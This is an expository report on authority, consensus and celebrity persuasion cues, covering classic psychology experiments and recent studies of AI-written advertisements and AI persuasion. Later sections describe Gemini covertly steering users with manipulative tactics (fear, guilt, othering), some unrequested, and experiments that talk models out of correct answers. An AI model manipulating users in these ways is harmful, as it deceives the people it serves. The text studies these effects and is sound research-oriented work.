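# Authority, consensus and celebrity endorsement as persuasion cues in AI-generated messages

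## Persuasion cues and how they change belief

Persuasion is the attempt to change people's beliefs, attitudes or choices through communication. A message can offer reasons, or it can offer substitutes for them, such as a doctor's approval of a treatment, its popularity with customers, or its use by a well-known athlete. Psychologists call these substitutes peripheral cues, meaning features of a message or its source that change a judgement without the recipient weighing the arguments. They have studied these cues since the middle of the twentieth century, for most of that time using messages that people wrote. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write on request, can now add a cue to any message with almost no effort.

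A language model can write an advertisement like the one below in a few seconds. The product, the doctor and the athlete do not exist.

> Velinoct helps you drift off naturally. Each capsule contains 200 mg of magnesium, a mineral your muscles need to relax. "I recommend it to my own patients," says sleep physician Dr Irena Malloway. Most users say they fall asleep faster. Tennis champion Luca Ferrant never travels without it.

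Dr Malloway's recommendation is an authority cue, a sign that a knowledgeable person or body supports a claim. Credentials, awards and citations are also authority cues. "Most users agree" is a consensus cue, a sign that many people, or many experts, hold a view or do something. The line about Ferrant is a celebrity endorsement, a recommendation that persuades through the endorser's fame or appeal rather than relevant knowledge. The sentence about magnesium is the only argument, and it is weak. All three cues are also fabricated cues, because the expert, the majority and the endorsement do not exist. Readers cannot tell this from the text, so the psychology of how cues work applies to both true and fabricated ones.

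### Two models of persuasion

By the 1970s, research on such cues had produced conflicting results. An expert source sometimes raised agreement, sometimes made no difference and sometimes lowered it. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, proposed a theory to explain when each happens. Elaboration is the amount of thought a recipient gives to the arguments in a message, and they treat it as a continuum from no thought to scrutiny of every argument. Their example is a message from the US Treasury Secretary in favour of a tax reform. One citizen reworks their own taxes under the new rules, consults tax attorneys and lists the pros and cons. Another supports the plan because the Secretary seems credible. The first citizen's attitude changes by the central route, through weighing arguments, and the second's by the peripheral route, through a cue.

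How much a person elaborates depends on motivation and ability. Motivation is higher when people are directly affected by the topic, are responsible for the judgement, or have a high "need for cognition", a lasting enjoyment of effortful thinking. Distraction lowers ability, while background knowledge and a clearly written message raise it. Someone who badly wants to know whether magnesium helps with sleep but has never studied physiology may have to rely on the doctor. Petty and Cacioppo quote an earlier argument that scrutinising every message would be irrational, because it would leave no time for the rest of life.

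Petty and Cacioppo predict that cues matter more relative to arguments as elaboration falls. This concerns relative weight, so a cue can still produce a large immediate change in an inattentive reader. They also predict that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to counterarguments. The proposed reason is that a person who works through arguments keeps calling up related beliefs and ties them more closely together.

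The evidence on durability is less clear than the prediction. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, review a 1985 experiment in which students read a case for compulsory final-year examinations, with either strong arguments from a prestigious source or weak arguments from a source of low prestige. The strong version still had an advantage 10 to 14 days later among students who thought the examinations might come to their own university, but not among those who thought the plan concerned a distant one. Because prestige and strong arguments always came together, Kruglanski and Thompson point out that the lasting effect may have come from how carefully students thought, regardless of what they thought about. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that careful thought makes attitudes last, but weaker evidence that attitudes based on a cue must fade.

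Shelly Chaiken developed a second theory, the heuristic-systematic model, independently and at about the same time. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, describe systematic processing in much the way Petty and Cacioppo describe the central route. In heuristic processing, people apply simple rules they have learned from experience, such as "experts know best" and "consensus implies correctness". Because experts tend to be right, people come to infer that the next expert is right too. A rule can affect a judgement only if it is stored in memory, comes to mind, and is regarded by the person as reliable.

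Chaiken's account of when people stop thinking is more exact than the earlier discussion of motivation. People prefer to reach a judgement with the least effort, but they also want a certain degree of confidence in it, which Chaiken calls the sufficiency threshold. If a cue gives them that much confidence, they stop there. If it does not, and they are able to go on, they turn to the arguments. The doctor's word in the Velinoct advertisement may be enough for a mildly curious reader, but a reader who takes heart medication wants more confidence and looks up what magnesium does.

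Chaiken (1980) ran the first test. Undergraduates read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or disparaged undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a policy such as moving from semesters to trimesters. Students who expected to discuss that policy in a later session responded to the number of arguments and ignored the administrator's likability. Students who expected to discuss something else did the reverse. The first group also remembered more of the arguments and reported more thoughts about the issue, as one would expect if they had been thinking harder.

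The two theories differ most over what happens when a person uses cues and arguments together. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write that the elaboration likelihood model makes the routes mutually exclusive. Kruglanski and Thompson, quoting Petty's own later review, report that it allows both to operate at once, with more of one meaning less of the other. Their reading seems fairer. In Chaiken's model there need be no trade-off. Arguments may override a cue that points the other way, or a cue may add to the effect of arguments that agree with it, or it may affect how the person interprets the arguments. People also have motives besides accuracy. Someone defending a cherished view may apply "experts know best" to an expert who agrees with them and use a different rule when the expert disagrees.

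### The razor experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) reported the best-known test with famous endorsers in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. They gave 160 undergraduates at the University of Missouri a booklet of twelve magazine advertisements, the sixth for a fictitious disposable razor called Edge. The experiment crossed three factors with two levels each, and the experimenters randomly assigned 20 students to each of the eight resulting versions.

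The experiment varied students' involvement through a promised gift and a planned trial sale. High-involvement students learned that they would choose a brand of disposable razor to take home and that Edge razors would soon be on trial sale in their own city. Low-involvement students learned that they would choose a toothpaste and that the trial was taking place only on the East Coast. The experiment also varied the quality of five arguments for the razor. The strong arguments included the claims that the handle was ribbed to prevent slipping and that the blade had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak ones included the claims that the razor floated, came in various colours and gave no more cuts than the competition. Finally, the endorsers were either two well-liked sports celebrities, one from golf and one from tennis, under the headline "Professional Athletes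 Agree", or ordinary-looking people under "Bakersfield, California Agrees". In earlier tests, most people had judged the celebrities' fame irrelevant to the merits of a razor.

Students then rated the razor on three scales from −4 to +4, and the experimenters averaged the three ratings into one attitude score. The mean scores were as follows.

| Involvement and endorser | Weak arguments | Strong arguments |
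|---|---|---|
| Low, ordinary citizens | −0.12 | 0.96 |
| Low, celebrities | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| High, ordinary citizens | −1.10 | 1.98 |
| High, celebrities | −1.36 | 1.80 |

Averaged over the two sets of arguments, celebrities raised the attitudes of low-involvement students by about 1.1 points. They lowered those of high-involvement students by about 0.2 points, a difference well within chance. Replacing weak arguments with strong ones raised attitudes by about 3.1 points under high involvement and 0.9 under low involvement. The interactions of involvement with endorser (p < 0.02) and with arguments (p < 0.0001) were both statistically significant.

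In the low-involvement rows, students with no stake in razors still responded to the arguments nearly as much as they responded to the athletes. Even at low elaboration, they gave the arguments some thought.

The celebrity athletes had no significant effect on how likely students said they were to buy Edge, but the quality of the arguments did. On a four-point scale, students averaged 2.23 after strong arguments and 1.68 after weak ones. Attitudes correlated more strongly with these intentions under high involvement (0.59) than under low involvement (0.36), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among low-involvement students, the athletes raised the share who recalled seeing a razor advertisement from 52 to 75 percent but lowered the share who could pick out the brand name from 85 to 70 percent.

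The claim that involved students thought harder about the razor rests on the pattern of attitudes, not on any direct measure of thinking. Petty and colleagues asked students to list the thoughts they had had about the razor, and got an average of 1.18 each, with no difference between conditions. They suggest, plausibly, that the question came too late, after all twelve advertisements. A reviewer proposed that students had lacked the capacity to take in both source and message. Petty and colleagues answered that students had set their own pace. They added that the involved students recognised and liked the athletes as much as the others did, although the involved students' opinion of the razor did not depend on the celebrities.

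### One name, several roles

"Peripheral" describes the role a piece of information plays in a judgement, and the same piece can change roles. Petty and colleagues warn against treating endorsers and experts as always peripheral and product facts as always central. In their earlier experiment with a shampoo advertisement, attractive endorsers had as much effect on involved readers as on uninvolved ones. Their explanation, offered after the fact, is that good-looking hair is evidence about a shampoo. In another study, the number of arguments worked as a cue for uninvolved readers, who assumed that more is better, though Chaiken's uninvolved students had been no more persuaded by six arguments than by two. Petty and Briñol argue more generally, in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, that any feature of the source, message, recipient or setting can influence attitudes by affecting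 one of a few key processes.

Dr Malloway's name could work in at least four ways. A reader skimming the page may accept the claim just because of the name. A reader unsure whether the advertisement is worth attention may read on because of it, which can hurt the seller. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1983 study in which an attractive source led people to read more carefully, which raised agreement when the arguments were strong and lowered it when they were weak. A careful reader may treat the name as an argument, reasoning that a physician who sees hundreds of insomniacs would notice whether a supplement helps. The name may also bias how that reader interprets the rest of the text.

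The evidence for this last role comes from *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994). Participants read a favourable description of a new telephone answering machine, the XT-100, attributed either to *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or to a promotional pamphlet from the discount chain Kmart. Its arguments were strong, weak or an ambiguous mix of both. Half of the participants believed that their opinion would carry much weight and that the machine would be sold in their area. The rest believed that their opinion hardly mattered and that the machine would be sold elsewhere.

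Chaiken and Ledgerwood report that people in the low-importance group followed the source and ignored the quality of the arguments. In the high-importance group, when clear arguments contradicted the source (weak ones from *Consumer Reports* or strong ones from Kmart), the arguments alone decided attitudes. When clear arguments agreed with the source, each had its own effect. When the arguments were ambiguous, the source affected this group's attitudes directly and also changed what people thought about the machine while they were considering it carefully. The same mixed description prompted more favourable thoughts under the magazine's name than under Kmart's. *The role of mood and message ambiguity* (1994) found a related pattern in students whom the experimenters had made sad, whose thoughts about an ambiguous message leaned towards its credible source.

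Attention alone does not always protect readers against persuasion cues. A respected name biased careful readers when the evidence was mixed, as it is for many real claims about diets, policies and supplements.

### The single-process objection

If one piece of information can play so many roles, persuasion may involve only one process. Kruglanski and Thompson argue for this in their theory, the unimodel. In their view, cues and arguments are both evidence, and people draw conclusions from both by if-then reasoning. Kruglanski (2020), in *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change*, sets the two out as parallel syllogisms, with the same steps but different content. For the supplement, the argument starts from the premise that if a capsule relaxes the muscles, it helps with sleep. This one relaxes the muscles, so it helps with sleep. The cue starts from the premise that if a sleep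 physician recommends a capsule, it helps with sleep. A sleep physician recommends this one, so it helps with sleep.

Dozens of experiments found that involvement strengthens arguments and weakens cues. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that this happened because the experimenters had made the cues easy to process. They reviewed thirteen of the most-cited studies, including the razor experiment. In most, the cue was a picture or a short statement and the arguments were far longer. The cue came first in nine studies and alongside the arguments in the other four. A short item at the top of the page suits a reader making little effort, and a long one further down suits a reader making more, whether the item is a cue or an argument.

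In a test of a long expertise cue, about a hundred students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker and then his letter supporting compulsory final-year examinations. For half of the students, the résumé showed long work on university curricula. For the other half, it showed work on physical education in elementary schools. The letter was the same for everyone. Students who thought the examinations might come to Maryland rated the policy at 0.22 after the expert's résumé and −0.95 after the other, on a scale from −4 to 4. Students who thought the plan concerned universities in the Midwest showed no reliable difference. Expertise therefore had a reliable effect only on people with a stake in the matter, which is the reverse of the usual result.

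In a second experiment, every student had a stake, and half of them had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while reading. The expert's advantage disappeared among those students. A third experiment added a version with the credentials cut to about 50 words. Distraction reduced the effect of expertise only when the credentials were long.

The article drew fifteen commentaries, including ones from Petty and from Chaiken with their respective colleagues. The pair responded in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). Petty and colleagues had already provided a much-used defence of the elaboration likelihood model in their 1983 razor paper, where they wrote that facts about a source can persuade by the central route. On that reading, the Maryland students who studied a page of credentials were doing ordinary central-route thinking about a relevant fact. *Dual routes or a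 one-way to persuasion?*, a later defence of the model, goes further. It concludes that the unimodel explains nothing the older theory cannot, and that distinguishing between kinds of process still helps us understand when and how attitudes change.

The defence works, but hardly any result about expertise could count against a theory that treats expertise as a cue whenever it sways inattentive readers and as an argument whenever it sways attentive ones. The two camps still agree that the amount of thought matters, and that brief, prominent signs have an advantage with readers who give a message little of it. Whichever theory is right, the Maryland experiments raise a concern about AI-written messages. In those experiments, a full page of credentials persuaded the careful readers, and a language model can produce a full page as easily as a single line.

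### What counts as an effect

The razor experiment changed attitudes but not buying plans, so it matters which outcome a study measures. A belief is a claim that a person accepts as true, with more or less confidence, such as "magnesium shortens the time it takes to fall asleep". An attitude, in Petty and Cacioppo's definition, is a general evaluation of a person, object or issue, such as liking Velinoct. A preference ranks one option above another. Behaviour is what the person does. A reader can like Velinoct because the tennis champion endorses it, yet believe nothing new about magnesium, prefer a cheaper brand and buy neither.

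Researchers often measure whatever is easiest to ask about. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies that compared AI-written with human-written persuasion. Of the twelve effects they extracted, ten concerned attitudes, one concerned a stated intention and one concerned behaviour (whether people went along with the persuader's answers in a quiz). Two of the ten used "perceived message effectiveness", which asks people how persuasive they find a message. Hölbling and colleagues caution that this measure may overstate real persuasion.

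The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in belief or attitude between people who received it and a control group who did not, usually measured in percentage points. Suppose researchers assign people at random, and 38 percent of those who saw the advertisement think that Velinoct works, against 30 percent of those who saw no advertisement. The whole advertisement has a persuasive effect of 8 points. To find how much Dr Malloway added, the researchers need a third group who read the same text without the doctor. If 35 percent of that group think Velinoct works, the authority cue contributed 3 of the 8 points.

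Many studies lack one of these groups. Everyone in the razor experiment saw an Edge advertisement, so the results show how much better athletes did than citizens of Bakersfield, but not whether either did better than no advertisement. Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations), but the difference could be this small whether both had a large effect or neither had any. Their search also ended in May 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones it covered.

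### Persuasive power and worth as evidence

A persuasive effect measures how far people move. Whether they ought to have moved is a separate matter, and it depends on how well the cue separates true claims from false ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this. It is the probability of seeing a sign if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, has a simple form in odds:

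odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives Velinoct a 20 percent chance of working, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that sleep physicians publicly recommend 60 percent of the supplements that work and 15 percent of those that do not. The likelihood ratio of a recommendation is 60/15, or 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, so after seeing a recommendation the reader should give Velinoct a 50 percent chance. If sellers can instead print a physician's praise for any product at will, the praise is equally likely whether or not the product works. The ratio is then 1, and the reader should stay at 20 percent. If readers move to 50 percent in both cases, the cue is equally persuasive in both, but the change in belief is justified only in the first.

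Kruglanski and Thompson have a similar idea of evidence. They also treat a sign as relevant when it changes the probability of a conclusion, but for them the link depends on what the recipient believes. A person who believes that experts are right will treat expertise as evidence. The likelihood ratio instead depends on how often the sign actually accompanies the truth, and a person's belief about that can be badly wrong.

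People can even respond to a cue they consider worthless. In trials before the razor experiment, most people judged an athlete's fame irrelevant to the quality of a razor, in effect giving it a likelihood ratio of about 1. Fame still raised uninvolved students' attitudes toward the razor by more than a point.

Motivated readers are somewhat better at weighing a cue by its reliability. Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe a 1998 experiment by Darke and colleagues, who told college students, without giving any arguments, that 80 percent of students in a poll supported, or opposed, a plan for comprehensive examinations. The poll had covered either 10 students or 1,000, and the larger poll is the better guide to student opinion. Students who expected to sit the examinations gave more weight to the larger poll, while those who believed the plan was ten years off followed the majority whatever the poll's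 size.

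## How language models write cues and pass them on

How much a cue should persuade a reader depends partly on how it got into the text. Dr Malloway's praise could have reached readers in four ways. The seller may have asked a language model to write an expert endorsement, or supplied the quotation and asked for an advertisement built around it. The seller may also have asked only for a persuasive advertisement, and the model added the doctor's endorsement without being asked. Or a customer may have asked a chatbot about sleep supplements, and the chatbot repeated praise from the seller's website.

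The source of a cue determines who could have checked it. If the seller supplied a quotation, its accuracy depends on the seller's honesty. A model that has to write an endorsement without being given an endorser can invent the endorser. If the model adds a doctor's endorsement without being asked, even the seller may not know whether the doctor exists. A customer who gets the praise from a chatbot may never see the website it came from.

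### Cues written on request

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human advertisements that used the same persuasion principle. They randomly assigned 800 people in the United States to four principles, 200 to each. Authority meant expert endorsements and professional credibility. Consensus meant popularity among users, and scarcity meant limited or short-lived offers. The fourth, which they call cognition, meant an appeal to reasoning and product features.

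Each participant saw two advertisements side by side for a phone called the Xphone. People had made one. For the other, the researchers generated text with three language models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4) and pictures with Midjourney. One of the researchers, a computer scientist with no training in advertising, picked the version to show. Participants chose the advertisement they preferred before hearing that AI had made one of them.

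| Principle | Preferred the AI advertisement | Preferred the human advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Consensus | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Reasoning | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Scarcity | 51.5% | 48.5% |

The AI advantage was statistically significant for every principle except scarcity. Meguellati and colleagues conclude that language models are especially good at using credibility and popularity. This conclusion is about how well AI uses a cue, and it leaves open how much the cue itself persuades. Both advertisements in the authority group relied on authority, so a preference for one cannot show what authority added to either.

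As with Dr Malloway's endorsement, measuring that requires a version of each advertisement without the cue, and this experiment had none. Suppose 30 percent of readers want the phone after reading an AI-written advertisement with no expert and 36 percent after reading the same advertisement with one, while the figures for a human-written advertisement are 28 and 32 percent. The expert then adds 6 points to the AI version and 4 to the human one, so the cue's effect is 2 points larger in the AI version.

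The order of the rows does not rank the principles either. A score of 63 percent could come from a strong AI advertisement or a weak human one, and each principle had only one pair of advertisements. The 3.5-point gap between authority and reasoning is also well within what chance could produce in groups of 200.

The experiment measured which advertisements participants preferred, not what they believed about the phone or whether they planned to buy it. Pictures also played a large part. About a third of participants commented on the AI advertisements' colours or the fit between picture and text. One wrote that the darker colours gave an advertisement "the mood of a professor's lecture room". Some of the authority may therefore have come from the picture, and the experiment cannot separate it from the authority in the words.

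At the end of the study, Meguellati and colleagues asked participants which advertisement AI had made, and 58.4 percent answered correctly. Of those, 50.3 percent had chosen the AI advertisement, compared with 71.5 percent of those who answered wrongly. The researchers interpret the gap as a penalty for work that people recognise as AI-made. But participants guessed after choosing, so some may have assumed that a person made the advertisement they liked.

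### Cues that the user supplies

A small experiment from Leiden University comes closer to testing what cues add, because some participants saw posts without them. In the bachelor's thesis *Does Structured Grounded Generation Improve Consumer Response to AI-Generated Social Media Posts?*, Lu (2026) showed 261 adults one restaurant post each. The same language model wrote all 40 posts, five for each of four restaurants in each of two conditions. Using many posts makes it less likely that one unusually good or bad text decides the result.

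In the plain condition, the model received a simple prompt and basic facts about the restaurant. In the other, it also received facts that signal authority, such as the founding year, and popularity, such as review scores. One of the resulting posts mentioned that the restaurant had served New York-style slices since 1975 and had a 4.4-star rating from more than 5,200 Google reviewers.

The richer posts made no detectable difference to people's stated intentions to visit, which averaged 3.49 on a five-point scale, against 3.47 for the plain posts. Readers did find the richer posts more credible, by 0.25 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.39). Lu treats the credibility result as exploratory, because under the preregistered plan it would get full weight only if intentions to visit had also changed. In the razor experiment, athletes similarly improved uninvolved students' attitudes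 but not their plans to buy.

Differences other than the cues may explain the credibility gain. The richer posts also followed a fixed structure, ended with a call to action and were checked for unsupported claims, and readers rated them as more specific.

The lack of an effect on intentions to visit is also weak evidence that there is none. The confidence interval for the odds of a higher rating runs from about a third lower to about a half higher, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. Intentions to visit, click on and save the post were each measured with a single question and correlated very little with one another (0.04 to 0.16), and answers that noisy could hide a real effect.

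Lu's thesis illustrates a practical difference between giving a model cues and asking it to produce them. The richer process allowed only claims that appeared on a card of facts about the restaurant. This rule can stop a model from inventing a review score, but if the score on the card is false, the model will write it into the post.

### Cues that a model adds unasked

Google DeepMind ran a much larger study of what a model does when it has a goal but no instructions about tactics. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five exchanges to Gemini 3 Pro,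 which had hidden instructions to win them over to one side. Afterwards everyone rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by donating part of their payment.

Half of the people who talked to the model got a version with instructions to use manipulative cues. The other half got a version with the same hidden goal but no request for such cues, and with instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive. The researchers then had another language model search the replies for eight cues:

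- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- creating doubt about the people and institutions around the user
- creating doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- social conformity pressure

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the automatic coder only on that subject. In those conversations, 30.3 percent of replies contained at least one of the eight cues when the instructions asked for them, compared with 8.8 percent when the instructions did not. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common.

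The list overlaps little with the cues in the Velinoct advertisement, since it includes neither authority nor celebrity. Social conformity pressure is related to consensus, but it means pressing someone to follow the norms of a person or group. "Most users say they fall asleep faster" reports a majority without pressing anyone to join it. The 8.8 percent therefore does not measure how often a model adds an expert or a majority on its own, but it does show that a model with a persuasive goal will sometimes use tactics nobody requested.

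The model used these cues unasked, but it still had instructions to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues ran a separate set of conversations in which a language model played the user. When Gemini's only task was to help this simulated user decide, 1.9 percent of its replies contained one of the eight cues. The figure rose to 22.3 percent when Gemini was given the goal of persuading, and to 64.5 percent when it was asked to use the cues. Most of the unrequested cues seem to come from the goal of persuading, although Gemini evidently used more cues with simulated users than with real ones.

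The exact rates are uncertain. The automatic coder agreed with expert labels about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but with human labels only 57 percent of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the coder had flagged. The gap between 8.8 and 30.3 percent is probably too large for coding errors to explain fully.

### More cues, but not always more persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues used the two versions of the model to compare persuasion with and without a request for manipulative cues. The table shows the percentage of people who switched to the side the cards or the model favoured, among those whose first answer was on the opposite side. The percentages were calculated from the study's counts.

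| Subject | Information cards | AI with a persuasive goal | AI also told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the instruction more than tripled the share of replies with a cue, but the difference between 46 and 49 percent could easily be due to chance. About 15 percent of people donated in both AI groups. On finance, the two versions again changed people's minds about equally often, though the version with manipulative instructions more often strengthened views people already held (49 against 42 percent).

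In the health conversations, by contrast, the instruction raised the share of people who switched by 14 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. Akbulut and colleagues did not count the cues in these conversations, so it is hard to know whether they were responsible. People also rated the version without the instruction as less knowledgeable (2.78 out of 5, against 3.32), so it may have been worse at discussing supplements. The finding that extra cues bring no extra persuasion is therefore fairly solid for policy but doubtful for health.

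The health cards complicate the comparison further. Akbulut and colleagues presented them as reviews from a focus group, while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions and the policy cards summarised search results. The health cards were the most effective, and the researchers suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more. If so, the control group was itself responding to a sign of what other users thought. This remains a guess, because the three topics differed in many other ways.

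Akbulut and colleagues also looked at whether people changed their views more in conversations that contained a particular cue. Views changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those with othering or doubt about one's surroundings. These correlations were not corrected for the number of comparisons, and the causation could run the other way. For example, a model may appeal to fear because the person is not changing their mind.

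This analysis covered only the four cues with more than 150 observations. The reported findings do not include social conformity pressure, the one cue on the study's list that resembles consensus, so there is no separate estimate of its effect.

### Language models as recipients of cues

A chatbot that searches the web reads persuasion cues written by other people before it answers. It may copy those cues into its answer, or the cues may change what it answers. Several experiments have tested the second possibility by asking a model a question, exposing it to persuasion and asking again. They measure stated beliefs, meaning the positions a model gives when asked, and do not assume that the model has convictions.

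Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds of conversation about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that some models judged safe to help with and others did not. The persuading model used one of five techniques, two of which resemble the cues covered in this report. "Norms" appealed to how common a view is or to what other people expect. "Elite cues" pointed to high-status people who hold the view, which combines authority with celebrity. In a comparison condition, two models debated the question from opposite sides using any tactics. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the stated belief changed.

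| Model | Open debate | Information | Norms | Elite cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 41.1 | 42.2 |

GPT-5 changed its answer more often under norms and elite cues than in open debate, and most often when the persuader relied on information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed least under elite cues. Geng and colleagues attribute its stability partly to its tendency to refuse unsafe requests, which made it more likely to persuade the other model. The ranking of strategies also depends on the measure. When the researchers asked for agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, DeepSeek V3.1 moved furthest under elite cues, by 25.4 points, compared with 18.8 points when the persuader used information.

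These results don't isolate the effect of the famous names. A model that uses them over ten rounds of argument probably makes other arguments too, and no condition had the same arguments without the names. In the table, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of technique. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the source. They asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech, then tried to talk each model out of its correct answers with up to four false messages. In some conversations they added a note that gave the source a supervisory role or presented it as a member of the model's own group ("one of us"). They compared these with conversations that used the same kinds of messages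 without a note.

The supervisor note had opposite effects on different models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 55 percent of the general-knowledge questions without the note and 68 percent with it. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, switched on 91 percent without the note and 73 percent with it. The group note had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B but reduced Mistral 7B's switching about as much as the supervisor note did. Both notes barely affected GPT-4o-mini on these questions.

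A supervisor has the power to give orders, which is different from a sleep physician's expert knowledge. The results are therefore better evidence about source labels in general than about expertise. Some of the messages without a note also appealed to credibility, so the comparison was not entirely free of authority cues.

The six models resisted switching to the wrong answer least often on medical questions, at an average of 18 percent, compared with 44 percent on general knowledge questions. A plain instruction to keep to correct answers helped some models a great deal. On questions that had caused failures before, it raised GPT-4o-mini's resistance rate from 60 to 95 percent, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 13 to 39 percent.

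### From a source to the user

Geng and colleagues also tested ordinary reading, which is closer to what a chatbot does with most web pages than ten rounds of argument. The models answered 51 political survey questions, read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures on one side, and then answered the questions again. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2 percent of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 on 18.4 percent and GPT-5 on 13.5 percent, usually towards the side of the text.

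When the models instead searched the web and wrote their own research reports, the changes were smaller, ranging from 1.7 percent for GPT-5 to 10.8 percent for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues point out that research tools often keep only short excerpts and summaries of what they find. That may limit how much a single source can influence the answer. This matters because searching is closer to what a chatbot does when someone asks about a supplement.

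Geng and colleagues then tried to find out what in the long texts had changed the answers. They blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question and had Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 read the rest. The shifts in the answers did not consistently shrink. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90 percent of the selected cases, both when it read the full text and when 200 sentences were missing. They conclude that the general framing of a text mattered more than its specific information on the topic. However, they used only six texts and ten questions, and they measured relevance by similarity of meaning, so they may have missed evidence in other wording. They also did not examine whether expert names or claims of agreement were part of the framing.

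Models can also pass influence on to other models. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks of 18 to 42 AI agents, models that act on their own within the simulation. In each run, one or two agents were told to promote a position on a policy, and the others could post, comment, repost and quote. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured every other agent's position. In the runs with two opposing persuaders, agents that saw a persuader's posts tended to shift their position in the next round. Posts relayed by agents that had not been told to persuade anyone had a smaller but measurable association with such shifts.

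The agents rarely mentioned in their posts that their position had changed, so someone reading only the posts would have missed much of the change. The simulation tracked positions in general, not how an expert's name or a claimed majority spread. It also gave each agent a description of its current stance before it acted, which may have made shifts last longer.

Together, these experiments suggest two ways a cue on the seller's website could reach a customer through a chatbot. The chatbot may repeat the cue, as in "Sleep physician Dr Irena Malloway recommends Velinoct to her own patients." The customer can then look up the doctor and find that she does not exist. Or the cue may influence the chatbot's own assessment of the product, so that the customer reads only that Velinoct is a good choice for people who have trouble sleeping and has no name to check.

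The second route could also make one false cue look like two pieces of evidence. A customer who has seen the advertisement may take the chatbot's answer as independent support for it, even though both rely on the same invented doctor. The experiments with models as recipients did not show the models' answers to human readers, so it is still unknown how often this happens or how much it changes what people believe.

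## Authority: experts, credentials and citations

Suppose a customer looks up Dr Malloway and finds that she exists, treats insomnia and did praise Velinoct. Her praise may still be weak evidence that it works, depending on what she knows about supplements. An epistemic authority on a question is a person or body more likely than the reader to judge it correctly, because they know things the reader does not. In terms of the likelihood ratio, an authority is far more likely to approve of a product if it works than if it does not, and distinguishes the two cases better than the reader can.

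Authority in this sense depends on the question and the audience. A sleep physician can guide most people on insomnia but not on mortgages, and has less to teach another sleep physician. The supervisor notes in the experiment by Huang, Kwak and An invoked the power to command, which requires no such knowledge. Prestige is the esteem a person enjoys, and fame is being widely known. Prestige often comes from knowledge, so it is a rough guide to who knows what, but people also extend it to subjects the person has never studied.

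An advertisement might truthfully report that a Nobel laureate in physics recommends a diet. The prize is strong evidence that the laureate knows physics. If laureates endorse 50 percent of the diets that work and 40 percent of those that do not, the likelihood ratio is 1.25. A reader who gave the diet a 20 percent chance of working should then raise that estimate only to about 24 percent.

"Leading doctors recommend Velinoct" is weaker still. It names nobody, so a reader cannot find out who the doctors are, how many there are or what they said. A seller can nearly always find a few doctors among many thousands who will support almost anything, so the claim could be just as true of a useless product as of a good one.

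A quotation from an accurately quoted sleep specialist is much better evidence, but its value also depends on how the seller found the specialist. Suppose each specialist has a 60 percent chance of praising a supplement that works and a 10 percent chance of praising one that doesn't. Praise from one specialist picked at random then has a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose instead that the seller asks 20 specialists, who judge independently, and prints the most favorable answer. If the supplement is useless, the chance that at least one of them praises it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If it works, the chance is almost 100 percent. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.14, even though the specialist is real, competent and correctly quoted.

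### How far expertise moves people

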